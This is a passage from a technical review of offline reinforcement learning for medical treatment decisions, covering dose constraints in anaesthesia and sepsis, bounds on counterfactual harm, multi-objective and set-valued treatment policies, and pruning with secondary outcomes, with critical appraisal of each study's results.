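*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds absolute dose limits. The study used records of 614 anaesthetic episodes in burn patients aged 65 or over. Propofol, the main anaesthetic, can lower blood pressure dangerously, and adding a little ketamine may allow a smaller propofol dose. The policy changes the propofol rate by up to 15 micrograms per kilogram per minute in either direction and sets a ketamine rate between 0 and 20.

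The system has three safeguards. It is trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), and it then applies a *projection*, which moves any forbidden dose to the nearest permitted one. For example, the propofol rate may not exceed 100, so if the current rate is 95 and the policy proposes adding 12, the patient gets 100 instead of 107. Finally, the system makes no recommendation when its uncertainty is too high.

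Yuan and colleagues report that an "unconstrained" policy broke the hard limits 4.2% of the time and the full system 0.0% of the time. In their discussion they credit CQL with eliminating the violations, but in their methods section they define the unconstrained policy as CQL without the projection. The 4.2% is therefore the violation rate after CQL's conservative training, and the projection eliminated the remaining violations. They did not test a policy without conservative training, so the study can't show how many violations that training prevented. The 0.0% is also guaranteed by the design, since the projection would produce it for any policy.

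A separate count of "unsafe actions" is more informative. It was 6.8% for a model that imitated clinicians, 8.1% without the projection and 2.1% for the full system. Some of the full system's recommendations therefore counted as unsafe even though they respected every dose limit. Applying the projection after training also creates a mismatch, because the policy chooses its current dose as if it could give 107 later if necessary, but the cap prevents this at the bedside. Building the cap into the training would avoid this.

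Yuan and colleagues' system abstained in 7.3% of decision steps. It computes a confidence score out of 5 from the width of its forecasts, the number of recent measurements and the disagreement between several Q-functions. If the score is below 2.5, it withholds the dose and shows the doctor which data are missing, such as a recent test for an inflammatory marker. Yuan and colleagues didn't run the system without abstention, so its contribution to safety is unknown. *Policy Learning with Abstention* instead finds a set of policies that all perform almost equally well and abstains where they disagree.

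In simulation, blood pressure was in the target range 71.8% of the time under the full system and 62.3% under the model that imitated clinicians. The version without the projection reached 69.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the hard limits. All these outcomes come from a learned patient model, and the paper describes the same 614 episodes as both training and validation data. Yuan and colleagues call for a randomised trial with clinicians involved before anyone adopts the system.

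### Rules based on known hazards

Researchers can write limits like these by listing the ways treatment could injure a patient and turning each hazard into a rule. For vasopressors in sepsis, two obvious hazards are a dose that is too high and a sudden change in dose, which can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) cite earlier work on these hazards by Jia and colleagues (2020). They also check how often a policy without harm limits ran into them, which an estimate of the policy's average value would not have revealed. Typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The policy exceeded 0.75 in 7.44% of its decisions, compared with 2.27% for doctors, and changed the dose by more than 0.75 between steps in 21.00% of decisions, compared with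 2.45% for doctors.

Choosing a threshold is harder than identifying the hazard. Fang and colleagues cite a mortality of 90% among patients who receive more than 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. But doctors give such doses to people who are already close to death, so the figure doesn't show how many deaths the drug caused, and a ban could remove a last-resort treatment.

A list of hazards that covers excessive treatment must also include withholding a needed drug. Otherwise, a useless policy can satisfy it by not treating patients. When Fang and colleagues trained a policy with hand-written costs, it eliminated high doses and sudden changes by never giving a vasopressor.

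### Learning limits from what doctors avoid

Fang and colleagues' main proposal is to infer the limits from the records, an approach called *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. They assume that doctors respect safety limits, even unwritten ones. To generate examples of unsafe treatment to contrast with the doctors' behaviour, they first train a model to imitate the recorded treatments and predict their results. They then set the model's target reward unrealistically high, assuming that only reckless treatment would aim for it, and label the resulting ten-step sequences as violations. A second network learns a cost that is low for the doctors' sequences and high for the generated ones. This network uses the patient's history as well as the current state, so the same dose can be acceptable for one patient but get a high cost for another. An ordinary constrained algorithm then keeps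 this cost below a ceiling.

With the learned cost, the policy never exceeded 0.75 and never made a sudden change, but its highest dose was 0.11, barely inside the typical range. Doctors went above 0.75 in about one decision in 44, and this policy would have given all those patients a small fraction of that dose. Fang and colleagues say the policy isn't overly conservative, but it avoids high doses much as the policies with hand-written costs did.

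Their measure of quality takes equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors and selects the half whose recorded doses were closest to the policy's. They argue that if the policy is good, survivors should make up more than 50% of that half. Survivors made up 60.0% with the learned cost, 58.9% with the same algorithm and no cost, and 51.2% with the older policy. The learned limits therefore account for about one point of the nine-point gain, which is less than the variation between runs. Survivors also tend to need less vasopressor, so any policy that gives little of it will resemble their treatment. Off-policy estimates are inconclusive because one type ranked the policy first of ten and another ranked it last.

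The cost also rises with SOFA score, lactate and mortality. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the cost measures the quality of decisions, but it could instead measure how ill the patient is. The network learns to separate what doctors did from what a model generated, without training on any observed injury. Like the limits based on frequency, it can therefore treat common practice as good practice.

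### Patients who would have done better untreated

The harms discussed so far are events that appear in the records. A patient can also suffer *counterfactual harm*, which means doing worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) formally defined this harm using causal models in *Counterfactual harm*. They applied the definition to a dose-response model learned from trial data and found that choosing doses by their average effect led to needlessly harmful doses. They also found that they could reduce the harm considerably without losing effectiveness.

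*Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints* (Chaoge, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two treatments. One helps 70% of patients and harms 20%, while the other helps 40% and harms nobody. If each benefit and each harm is equally large, the first has the higher average effect, 50 against 40, so an algorithm that maximises average reward selects it. Chaoge and colleagues consider the second clearly preferable when the stakes are high. This is open to dispute because, if the outcome is survival, choosing the second treatment means ten more deaths per hundred patients. The case for the second treatment rests on the view that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which many doctors hold but data cannot confirm.

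A limit on this harm runs into a basic obstacle, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Even a perfect randomised trial reveals only how many people do well in each group. Here are two ways in which 100 patients might respond to the first treatment:

| | Well either way | Helped | Harmed | Ill either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | 0 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
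| Possibility 2 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

Suppose 70 of 100 patients would do well with treatment and 20 would do well without it. The treatment might harm none of them, or it might harm all 20 who would have done well without it. A trial would give the same result either way, and enrolling more people wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that the data almost never determine the harm rate. They do so only if, among patients with the same measurements, the outcome is certain either with treatment or without it.

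### Planning for the worst case

The data do limit the possibilities. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the probabilities of a good outcome with and without treatment for patients with measurements $X$. Kallus shows that the share harmed by treating everyone lies between

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu_0-\mu_1,\,0)]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[\min(\mu_0,\,1-\mu_1)],$$

and that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions. The upper limit follows from the fact that a harmed patient must be one who would do well untreated and also one who does badly when treated, so neither group can be smaller than the number harmed. In the example it is the smaller of 20% and 30%, so the harm rate could be anything from 0 to 20%.

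Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, maximise the expected benefit while keeping an upper bound of this kind below a ceiling. If the bound is correct, the true harm rate is below the ceiling too. However, this method can restrict even harmless treatments. Suppose the treatment that helps 40% and harms nobody is available to the same population, where 20% do well untreated. Then 60% do well with it, and a trial can again show only that its harm rate is between 0 and 20%. Under a ceiling of 5%, a policy with no further information could give it to only a quarter of patients.

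More information about patients can greatly lower the upper limit on harm. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the first example into two equal groups. In one, 38% do well untreated and 98% do well treated. In the other, 2% and 42% do. The overall results are still 20% and 70%, but the upper limit is now 2% in each group, so the policy could treat everyone.

When doctors already give a drug, withdrawing it can also cause harm, so *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) measures worst-case harm against an existing policy rather than against no treatment. It counts both patients made worse off by starting treatment and those made worse off by stopping. A limit on harm also needs to be paired with a benefit to maximise. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) points out that treating a random 5% of patients keeps the harm rate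 below 5% for any treatment but helps very few patients.

### Assuming a link between the two outcomes

Chaoge and colleagues argue that worst-case bounds give up too much benefit. They replace the range with a single estimate by assuming that a patient's two possible outcomes are

$$Y_t=\mu(x,t)+\sigma(x,t)\,U,\qquad U\sim N(0,1),$$

where $t$ is 1 with treatment and 0 without. The functions $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give the mean and standard deviation for patients with measurements $x$. The crucial assumption is that $U$, which might stand for a person's resilience, is the *same* number in both cases. A patient who would do unusually well untreated would then also do unusually well treated.

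Write $m=\mu(x,0)-\mu(x,1)$ for the average loss from treatment and $s=|\sigma(x,1)-\sigma(x,0)|$ for the difference in spread. The share of patients harmed and the average amount of harm are then

$$\text{harm rate}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right),\qquad \text{harm quantity}=m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)+\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-m^2/2s^2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The published formulas omit the absolute value in $s$, so they are correct only when treatment makes outcomes more variable, as it does in the paper's main experiments.

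Suppose a drug raises average blood pressure from 60 to 65 mmHg and the standard deviation from 8 to 12. Then $m=-5$ and $s=4$, so the harm rate is $\Phi(-1.25)$, or 10.6%. The harm quantity is 0.20 mmHg averaged over all patients, or about 1.9 mmHg per patient harmed. If the standard deviation had stayed at 8, the drug would have harmed nobody under this model.

These answers depend heavily on the shared $U$. If the two outcomes were independent for patients with the same measurements, the same means and standard deviations would give a harm rate of 36%. No data can decide between 10.6% and 36%, because that would require seeing both outcomes in one person. Chaoge and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is untestable and say it may fail when a treatment acts through a mechanism that is absent without it. A severe allergy to the drug would be an example, since an untreated patient's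 blood pressure would not reveal it.

Tests of the method used patient characteristics from two standard datasets, one about home visits to 672 children and one about 5,271 twin births. The outcomes were simulated, so the true harm could be counted. The table shows the harm rate under each ceiling and how much of the unconstrained policy's benefit was lost.

| Dataset | Ceiling | True harm rate | Benefit lost |
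|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits | none | 13.8% | – |
| | 3% | 5.0% | 6% |
| | 5% | 6.4% | 4% |
| Twins | none | 9.2% | – |
| | 2% | 4.6% | 7% |
| | 4% | 6.7% | 5% |

The ceilings cut harm by roughly a quarter to two thirds and reduced benefit only slightly, but the true harm rate exceeded the ceiling every time, even though the outcomes came from the kind of model the method assumes. Chaoge and colleagues attribute the excess to estimation error and suggest applying the ceiling to an upper confidence limit instead. Their comparison left out Li and colleagues' worst-case method, so the experiments don't show how much benefit it would have lost.

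When Chaoge and colleagues weakened the link between the two outcomes, the harm rate under a 3% ceiling was 3.9% in the home-visit data and 4.2% in the twins data. The benefit in the twins data also became erratic, with a mean of 6,871 and a standard deviation of 4,742 across runs. A hospital couldn't detect such problems, because it can't count counterfactual harm even in patients set aside for testing. The researchers recommend showing decision-makers the estimated benefit and harm at several ceilings, and repeating the analysis under different assumptions about how the two outcomes are related.

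For treatment over several days, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first estimates the counterfactual harm in each recorded decision and subtracts a penalty for it from the outcome. It then learns a Q-function from the adjusted records in the usual way. Researchers can use this adjustment with any learning algorithm, but an error in the harm estimate at one step affects what the policy learns about every earlier decision.

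## Balancing several treatment goals

A limit on harm works when someone can say in advance how much harm is acceptable. This is often impossible because patients weigh survival, comfort and time in hospital differently. Multi-objective methods estimate outcomes for each goal separately, so the same patient records can inform decisions for people with different preferences.

### Weights, priorities and Pareto-optimal choices

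Suppose doctors can choose between four treatments with these results:

| Treatment | Survival | Serious harm | Score with $w=0.2$ | Score with $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| B | 76% | 5% | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| C | 77% | 14% | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| D | 75% | 10% | 73.0 | 70.0 |

*Scalarisation* combines several outcomes into one number, usually through a weighted sum, which here is survival minus $w$ times harm. Treatment A scores $80-20w$ and B scores $76-5w$, so they tie at $w=4/15$, or about 0.27. A scores higher when $w$ is below this value, and B when it is above. At the tie, 15 serious harms count as much as 4 deaths. That weight might be too high if the harm is a temporary kidney injury, and about right if it is permanent dialysis.

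A *priority ordering* ranks the goals instead. If survival comes first, doctors would choose A, even if its survival advantage were only a tenth of a point. Allowing some slack makes the rule less rigid. For example, doctors could consider all treatments within 5 points of the best survival and choose the least harmful, which is B. With a slack of 3 points, only A and C qualify, and doctors would choose C because it is less harmful.

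A treatment or policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative improves one goal without worsening another. A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, but D is not, because B has higher survival and less harm. Doctors can discard D without agreeing on how to weigh survival against harm.

C is Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum ranks it first. At the weight where A and B tie, both score 74.7 and C scores 73.3. At every other weight, either A or B also scores higher than C. Missing C matters little in this example, because giving A to half the patients and B to the other half would produce 78% survival and 12.5% harm, which is better than C on both measures.

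A weighted sum of treatment goals can rule out moderate treatments, which matters when the scores describe how well each patient will feel. *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) gives an example with two goals, such as symptom relief and freedom from side effects. Two extreme treatments score (1, 9) and (9, 1), and a moderate one scores (4.9, 4.9). One of the extremes always ranks highest in a weighted sum, because their average, (5, 5), is better than the moderate treatment on both goals. But no patient experiences that average, and many would reasonably choose the moderate treatment. A fourth treatment, at (4.6, 4.6), is not Pareto-optimal, but Lizotte and Laber would keep it too, since a patient might be allergic to the slightly better one.

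### One policy for each weighting

The simplest multi-objective design trains a separate policy for each of several weightings of the treatment goals and lets doctors compare the results. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) applies this design to urinary tract infections. Doctors must choose an antibiotic days before the laboratory reports which drugs the bacteria resist. Second-line antibiotics work more often than first-line ones, but overusing them promotes resistance.

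The study used 15,806 specimens from 13,682 women at two Boston hospitals. The laboratory had tested every specimen against all four antibiotics under consideration, two first-line and two second-line, so the researchers knew whether each drug would have worked against the bacteria, including drugs the patient never took. This information, which very few medical datasets include, removes the need to estimate what an untried treatment would have done.

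Boominathan and colleagues set the reward to $\omega$ if the drug worked, plus $1-\omega$ if it was a first-line drug. A second-line drug is worth prescribing only if its chance of working is higher by at least $(1-\omega)/\omega$, which is about 14 percentage points when $\omega=0.88$. They also tested a rule closer to a priority ordering, which involves predicting which drugs will work and choosing a first-line drug whenever one is predicted to work. They trained on specimens from 2007 to 2013 and tested on 3,941 specimens from 2014 to 2016.

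| | Ineffective drug | Second-line drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Weighted sum, more second-line use | 9.0% | 28.2% |
| Weighted sum, little second-line use | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Priority rule, more second-line use | 8.9% | 33.1% |
| Priority rule, little second-line use | 10.9% | 0.8% |

All four policies did better than the doctors on both goals. For the two weighted-sum policies, the trade-off was about 15 extra second-line prescriptions for each ineffective prescription avoided. Doctors can judge that ratio much more easily than they can choose a value for $\omega$.

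This is stronger evidence than most offline studies provide, but "ineffective" means that the bacteria resisted the drug in the laboratory, not that the patient failed to recover. The comparison also does not account for doctors avoiding a first-line drug because of an allergy.

### A separate estimate for each goal

A *vector-valued Q-function* returns one number per goal instead of a single total. For treatment A, it would return an 80% chance of survival and a 20% chance of harm, and doctors could weigh the two themselves.

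Repeated decisions make this harder, because the results of today's treatment depend on what the patient chooses later. In an earlier method, Lizotte and others assumed that each patient's weights stay the same throughout. Lizotte and Laber object that a patient who has lived with a drug's side effects may care more about them when choosing the next drug. Their algorithm therefore considers every later policy that is optimal for *some* preference and that the chosen statistical model can represent. There can be many such policies. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) reports 61,659 possible rules for the second stage alone in a simplified analysis of a two-stage schizophrenia trial.

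Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018), in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, applied a vector-valued Q-function to four blood tests. Frequent testing is expensive and can contribute to anaemia. They used 6,060 admissions from MIMIC-III and decided every hour whether to order each test. The reward had four parts:

- a point for testing when the SOFA score had just risen by 2 or more;
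- a point for each type of treatment that started in the hour after a test;
- credit for a result that differed from the last one by more than a set amount;
- a cost that fades with time since the last test, from 0.85 after one hour to 0.37 after six and 0.02 after a day.

The policy orders a test only if ordering looks better on all four parts than waiting does. Since a test almost always looks worse on cost, Cheng and colleagues let the policy order one even if it looked somewhat worse on that part. They then added a test at the end of any 24-hour period in which the policy had recommended none.

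Cheng and colleagues report that their policy recommended 44% fewer white-cell counts and 27% fewer lactate tests than clinicians ordered. Much of this reduction may come from how they counted recommendations. They had set the slack so that the policy recommended about as many tests as clinicians had ordered in the training data, but for the comparison they counted only the first of any run of recommendations with no clinician order in between. They argue, plausibly, that the policy would not have repeated a recommendation once it had a result.

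The value estimates are doubtful as well. Riachi and colleagues point out that a policy that randomly ordered tests 1% of the time scored higher than clinicians on information gained, although clinicians tested far more often. They suspect the cause is a poor model of the clinician policy. Clinicians order no test in most hours, so a poor model can predict a low chance of testing for every hour.

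### Letting the clinician choose from a set

A *set-valued policy* recommends every acceptable treatment and leaves the final choice to the clinician and patient. Laber and colleagues build the sets by asking doctors only how large a difference in each outcome would matter clinically, not how to weight the outcomes. The policy recommends a single treatment if it is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise it recommends both.

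Suppose a difference of 3 points in survival or 10 points in harm matters. Treatment A is meaningfully better than B on survival but worse on harm, so the set of recommended treatments contains both. If the survival threshold is 5 points instead and the harm threshold stays at 10, the policy recommends B alone. If the thresholds are 5 and 20 points, neither difference matters and the set contains both. A doctor therefore needs to see the estimates along with the set, because a set containing both treatments can mean either a hard choice or an unimportant one.

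In simulations, Laber and colleagues compared these sets with weighted sums whose weights didn't match patients' preferences. When the two outcomes favoured different treatments for only 10% of patients, a fixed weight did well unless it was badly wrong. When they conflicted for 45% or 80% of patients, even a slightly wrong weight could do almost as badly as always choosing the worst treatment in the set. The sets gave steadier results, but the simulations assumed that clinicians would pick the better option for a given patient 75% of the time, which nobody had measured.

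The schizophrenia trial shows a weakness of the method, which is that it uses only the central estimate of each effect. Among 295 patients who entered the second stage, mostly because of side effects, olanzapine improved symptoms by about 6.5 percentile points compared with other drugs and worsened body mass index by about 8. Both differences exceeded the 5-point threshold, so the policy recommended both options for everyone. But the 95% interval for the symptom gain runs from roughly 0 to 13 points, so a small change in the data could have removed olanzapine from every patient's recommended set.

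Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, use sets for a different purpose. Their algorithm has a single goal, survival, and offers all treatments that do nearly as well as the best one, so that clinicians can consider side effects or preferences that the records lack. A treatment $a$ belongs to the set if

$$Q^\pi(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)\,V^*(s),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value in state $s$ and $\zeta$ is the accepted loss. $Q^\pi$ assumes that the clinician will choose the *worst* treatment in every later set. Without this precaution, small losses could accumulate. Losing 5% at each of 18 four-hourly decisions would leave only 40% of the value.

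Tang and colleagues tested this on 20,940 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 doses. With $\zeta=0.05$, half of the states had more than one acceptable dose. The estimated loss from choosing among the acceptable doses was 3% with one offline estimator and 8% with another.

Healthier patients had more options, which Tang and colleagues attribute to treatment mattering less for them. Another explanation is that the 5% margin is a percentage of the patient's value, which is lower for sicker patients. Survival earned +100 and death −100. Ignoring discounting, a patient with a 95% chance of survival has a value of 90, so the margin allows a loss of 2.25 percentage points of survival. A patient with a 60% chance has a value of 20, so the margin allows a loss of only 0.5 percentage points. Sicker patients would therefore get smaller sets of options even if treatment mattered equally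 for everyone.

Some sets also contained both no treatment and very high doses of fluid and vasopressor. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that either course led to a similar outcome. But if the families of some untreated patients had chosen comfort care, the records can't show that the two courses are equivalent for a patient who wants to live.

### A policy with an adjustable weighting

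A *preference-conditioned policy* takes the weights on the treatment goals as input, along with the patient's condition, so doctors can change the weights at the bedside without training a new policy.

*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) compared three adjustable policies with three single-objective baselines on MIMIC-IV. Two of the adjustable policies extended conservative Q-learning (CQL), and the third was a decision transformer, which generates treatments the way a language model generates text. The baselines were a policy that imitated clinicians, ordinary CQL, and a double deep Q-network, which uses Q-learning without a conservative penalty.

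The benchmark's two goals were survival and a short hospital stay. Length of stay measures the use of hospital resources, so the benchmark doesn't test how to balance survival against harm to the patient. A short stay is also an awkward goal because patients who die early have short stays too. The published description omits how the reward handles these deaths, the number of patients, and the list of treatments.

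Bansal and Sharma scored each policy at 11 weightings with two offline estimators. One reweights the recorded outcomes, and the other, fitted Q-evaluation, learns a Q-function for the policy being tested. With all the weight on survival, the results were:

| Policy | Reweighted outcomes | Width of interval | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 0.913 | 0.621 | 0.529 |
| Adaptive CQL variant | 0.760 | 0.889 | 0.325 |
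| Conditioned CQL variant | 0.707 | 0.918 | 0.352 |
| Ordinary CQL | 0.883 | 0.005 | 0.502 |
| Double deep Q-network | 0.664 | 0.002 | 0.574 |
| Imitation | 0.045 | 0.824 | 0.529 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the decision transformer is the most promising method. It had the highest fitted Q-evaluation score at seven of the 11 weightings, those that put between 10% and 70% of the weight on survival. But the table gives little reason to prefer it when survival matters most. Its lead over ordinary CQL in the first column is much smaller than the width of its interval, and by fitted Q-evaluation it only equals imitation and scores below the double deep Q-network. The results also differ widely between the two estimators. The double deep Q-network ranks fifth in the first column but first by fitted Q-evaluation, and imitation scores 0.045 and 0.529, although a policy that copies clinicians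 should be the easiest to evaluate.

The baselines were also at a disadvantage because Bansal and Sharma trained them only for equal weights, then scored them at all the other weightings. A fairer comparison would retrain them for each weighting. The benchmark also reports only the weighted total, so it doesn't show whether putting more weight on survival raises survival, as a doctor adjusting the weights would expect.

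### Who sets the weights

When a treatment mainly affects the patient, the patient has the best claim to set the weights. Laber and colleagues note that researchers can't know future patients' preferences when they collect the data, which is a good reason to offer sets of options or adjustable policies. Patients may still need a doctor's help to understand what a weight implies, and unconscious patients in intensive care can't be asked.

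Antibiotic resistance is different because much of the harm falls on other people. A woman with a urinary infection might sensibly want the drug most likely to work, whatever its class. Hospitals or public health authorities would have to decide how much future resistance should count.

Researchers can also try to infer the weights from what clinicians do. Riachi and colleagues discuss a 2019 study of patients on ventilators in which Yu and colleagues inferred seven weights, covering vital signs, time on the ventilator and failed attempts to remove the breathing tube. The resulting policy matched clinicians' sedative doses 54.2% of the time. A policy with seven equal weights matched them 53.5% of the time, even though the inferred weights were far from equal. Clinicians' behaviour was therefore compatible with very different priorities. Inferring weights this way also assumes that current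 practice is correct, as does inferring harm limits from records.

### An objective learned from clinical notes

Doctors' written judgements might reveal more about their priorities than the doses they choose. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score 25,370 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV from 1 to 5, based on discharge summaries, in which doctors describe a patient's illness, treatment and recovery. A 5 means a good recovery, a 3 means survival with severe lasting problems, a 2 means death after a long, expected decline, and a 1 means a sudden death that treatment might have prevented. Three clinicians checked 150 summaries, and the model's scores matched theirs almost as closely as theirs matched one another's (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

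Tan and colleagues then trained a network to assign a reward to each four-hour step, based on the patient's condition and the dose. It learned from pairs of stays, adjusting the rewards so that the stay with the better score received the higher total. In the underlying model, the probability that stay $i$ is better than stay $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}},$$

where $R$ is the total reward. Totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73%. Pairs counted for more when their scores were far apart and when both summaries said a lot about sepsis treatment.

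The scoring instructions, which the researchers wrote, contain most of the value judgements about survival, recovery and treatment burden, even though nobody had to give these goals numerical weights. For example, the instructions rank a slow, expected death above a sudden one, and some patients and families would reject that ranking.

Tan and colleagues used CQL to train a policy on the learned reward, then measured how far its doses were from those that patients in the test data had received. For each standard deviation farther from the policy's doses, patients had 0.84 fewer days alive without organ support in the first week, and their odds of dying were about 1.6 times as high. Distance from the doses of a policy trained on survival alone was about as strongly linked to mortality, but the link with days alive without organ support was stronger for the new policy than for any of the alternatives.

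Tan and colleagues say that these are associations, not causal effects. The policy favours low or moderate doses, so patients whose treatment differed greatly from it had often received a lot of fluid or vasopressor, and doctors give more of both to patients who are getting worse. The regression adjusts for how ill patients were at the start but not for what happened afterwards. One outcome, days without organ support, is also partly circular. A day on vasopressors can't count towards it, so a patient who received them when the policy would have withheld them scores worse by definition.

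The same problem may affect the reward, which consistently penalised higher doses in patients with low SOFA scores. Those doses may have been excessive, or the patients who received them may have been sicker than their scores suggested and therefore had worse summaries.

Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, training new policies on the Dutch records. The associations were weaker, but the policies ranked in the same order. The replication makes a chance result less likely, but the same confounding could be present in both cities.

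## Using secondary outcomes to rule out treatments

Survival is the most important outcome in intensive care, but an algorithm receives this feedback only once, at the end of a stay that may contain 18 four-hourly decisions. Lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, and the SOFA score provide feedback every few hours, but neither reliably predicts survival. *TECM* (2025) points out that platelet counts of 102 and 149 both add one point to SOFA, while a count of 99 adds two. SOFA also counts vasopressor use as a sign of organ failure, so starting the drug can raise the score even when it helps the patient.

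Researchers often add secondary outcomes to the survival reward with weights they set by hand. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives +15 for survival and −15 for death, subtracts 0.125 for each point that SOFA rises, and subtracts up to 2 for a rise in lactate. A lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by 1.52, about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. A doctor might weigh the two very differently.

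Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, use the frequent signals only to rule out treatments, then choose among the rest based on survival alone. This avoids choosing one set of weights.

### Pruning, then choosing

The first stage learns a vector-valued Q-function. For sepsis it has five components: survival, and the changes in SOFA and in lactate over one step and over two, with the signs reversed so that improvement counts as positive. During training, the algorithm draws random weightings $w$ of the five goals and adjusts the estimates so that, for each weighting,

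$$w^\top Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;w^\top r+\gamma\max_{a'}\,w^\top Q(s',a').$$

This is the ordinary Q-learning target for the weighted reward, although Shirali and colleagues use a softened version of the maximum.

One vector can't give the exact value for every weighting of the goals. Suppose the next state offers two treatments, worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) on two goals. The best achievable value is 10 if either goal counts alone and 5 if both count equally. The vector (10, 10) gives the correct value when only one goal counts, but it gives 10 instead of 5 when both count equally. Shirali and colleagues accept this error because the computation in Lizotte and Laber's exact approach grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

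To prune the treatments for a given patient, the algorithm then does the following:

1. Draw a random weighting $w$.
2. Give each treatment a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,w^\top Q(s,a)}$.
3. Draw one treatment from these probabilities.
4. Repeat this $m$ times and keep every treatment drawn at least once.

Shirali and colleagues set $m$ to at least three times the number of treatments, or 75 draws for 25 doses. With 75 draws, a dose with a 4% chance per draw survives pruning 95% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance survives 7% of the time. A dose with a chance of 1 in 75 survives 63% of the time, so two runs could permit different doses for the same patient.

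The second stage learns a new Q-function from survival alone. If $\Pi(s')$ is the set of treatments that survived pruning in the next state, the update is

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\,Q'\Big(s',\underset{a'\in\Pi(s')}{\arg\max}\;Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $Q'$ is an older copy of the Q-function that helps to limit overestimation. A shorter list of treatments helps as well. If 25 treatments are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the highest estimate is too high by about 2.0 standard errors on average. With four treatments, the excess is about 1.0.

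For hospital records, Shirali and colleagues add the penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL) at both stages and call the result pruned CQL.

### What pruning keeps and removes

Take four treatments with these (invented) estimates, and three equally likely weightings that put 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight on survival:

| Treatment | Survival | SOFA | Total at 10% | Total at 50% | Total at 90% |
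|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each of A, B and C has the highest total under one weighting, but D never does. Raising $\beta$ makes D less likely to be kept. With $\beta=5$, D has an 11% chance of being selected in each draw, so it has a 75% chance of being selected at least once in 12 draws and kept. With $\beta=40$, D is almost never kept, while A, B and C are each kept at least 98% of the time. Once D is ruled out, the second stage can still choose any of the other three, and a chance overestimate of patient survival under D can no longer affect the choice.

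Pruning can also remove the best treatment. If the algorithm used only the weightings with 10% and 50% on survival, it would keep A about 1% of the time at $\beta=40$, although A has the highest survival estimate. The second stage could not choose A once it was removed. Shirali and colleagues' claim that their method uses the noisy signals without compromising the main outcome holds only if the weightings give survival enough influence. In their simulator tests, survival received on average a tenth of the weight of each secondary signal, but its influence also depends on the scales of the rewards.

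Because pruning relies on weighted sums, a strict setting also tends to discard moderate treatments that no weighting ranks first.

### The cost of a wrong weight in simulation

Shirali and colleagues tested the method in a game about landing a spacecraft and in a simplified model of sepsis. In the sepsis model, a simulated doctor decides whether to give antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home once all vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped. A patient dies if three or more vital signs are abnormal. The final reward is +100 for discharge and −100 for death, but the researchers hid it in a random 90% of the training stays to imitate records with missing outcomes.

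In both environments, pruned Q-learning learned faster than Q-learning on the final reward alone, and it ended with better policies at every pruning strength tested.

The comparison with hand-set weights is more informative because both methods had access to the same signals. Ordinary Q-learning roughly matched pruning when the weight on the secondary signals was right. But in the sepsis simulator, raising that weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced its average return from 2 to −8, which was worse than ignoring the secondary signals. Pruned Q-learning stayed stable across a range of assumptions about the weights. Its advantage is therefore that it protects against a badly chosen weight, which is useful in a hospital, where nobody can try out several weights on patients.

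Adding random noise to the secondary rewards in the landing game did little damage until the noise obscured nearly all of the signal. But random errors tend to average out over many examples, unlike systematic ones. Shirali and colleagues note that severity scores may be biased for some groups of patients. If SOFA scores are consistently wrong for a group, pruning could consistently remove the wrong treatments for those patients, and the noise test would not reveal it.

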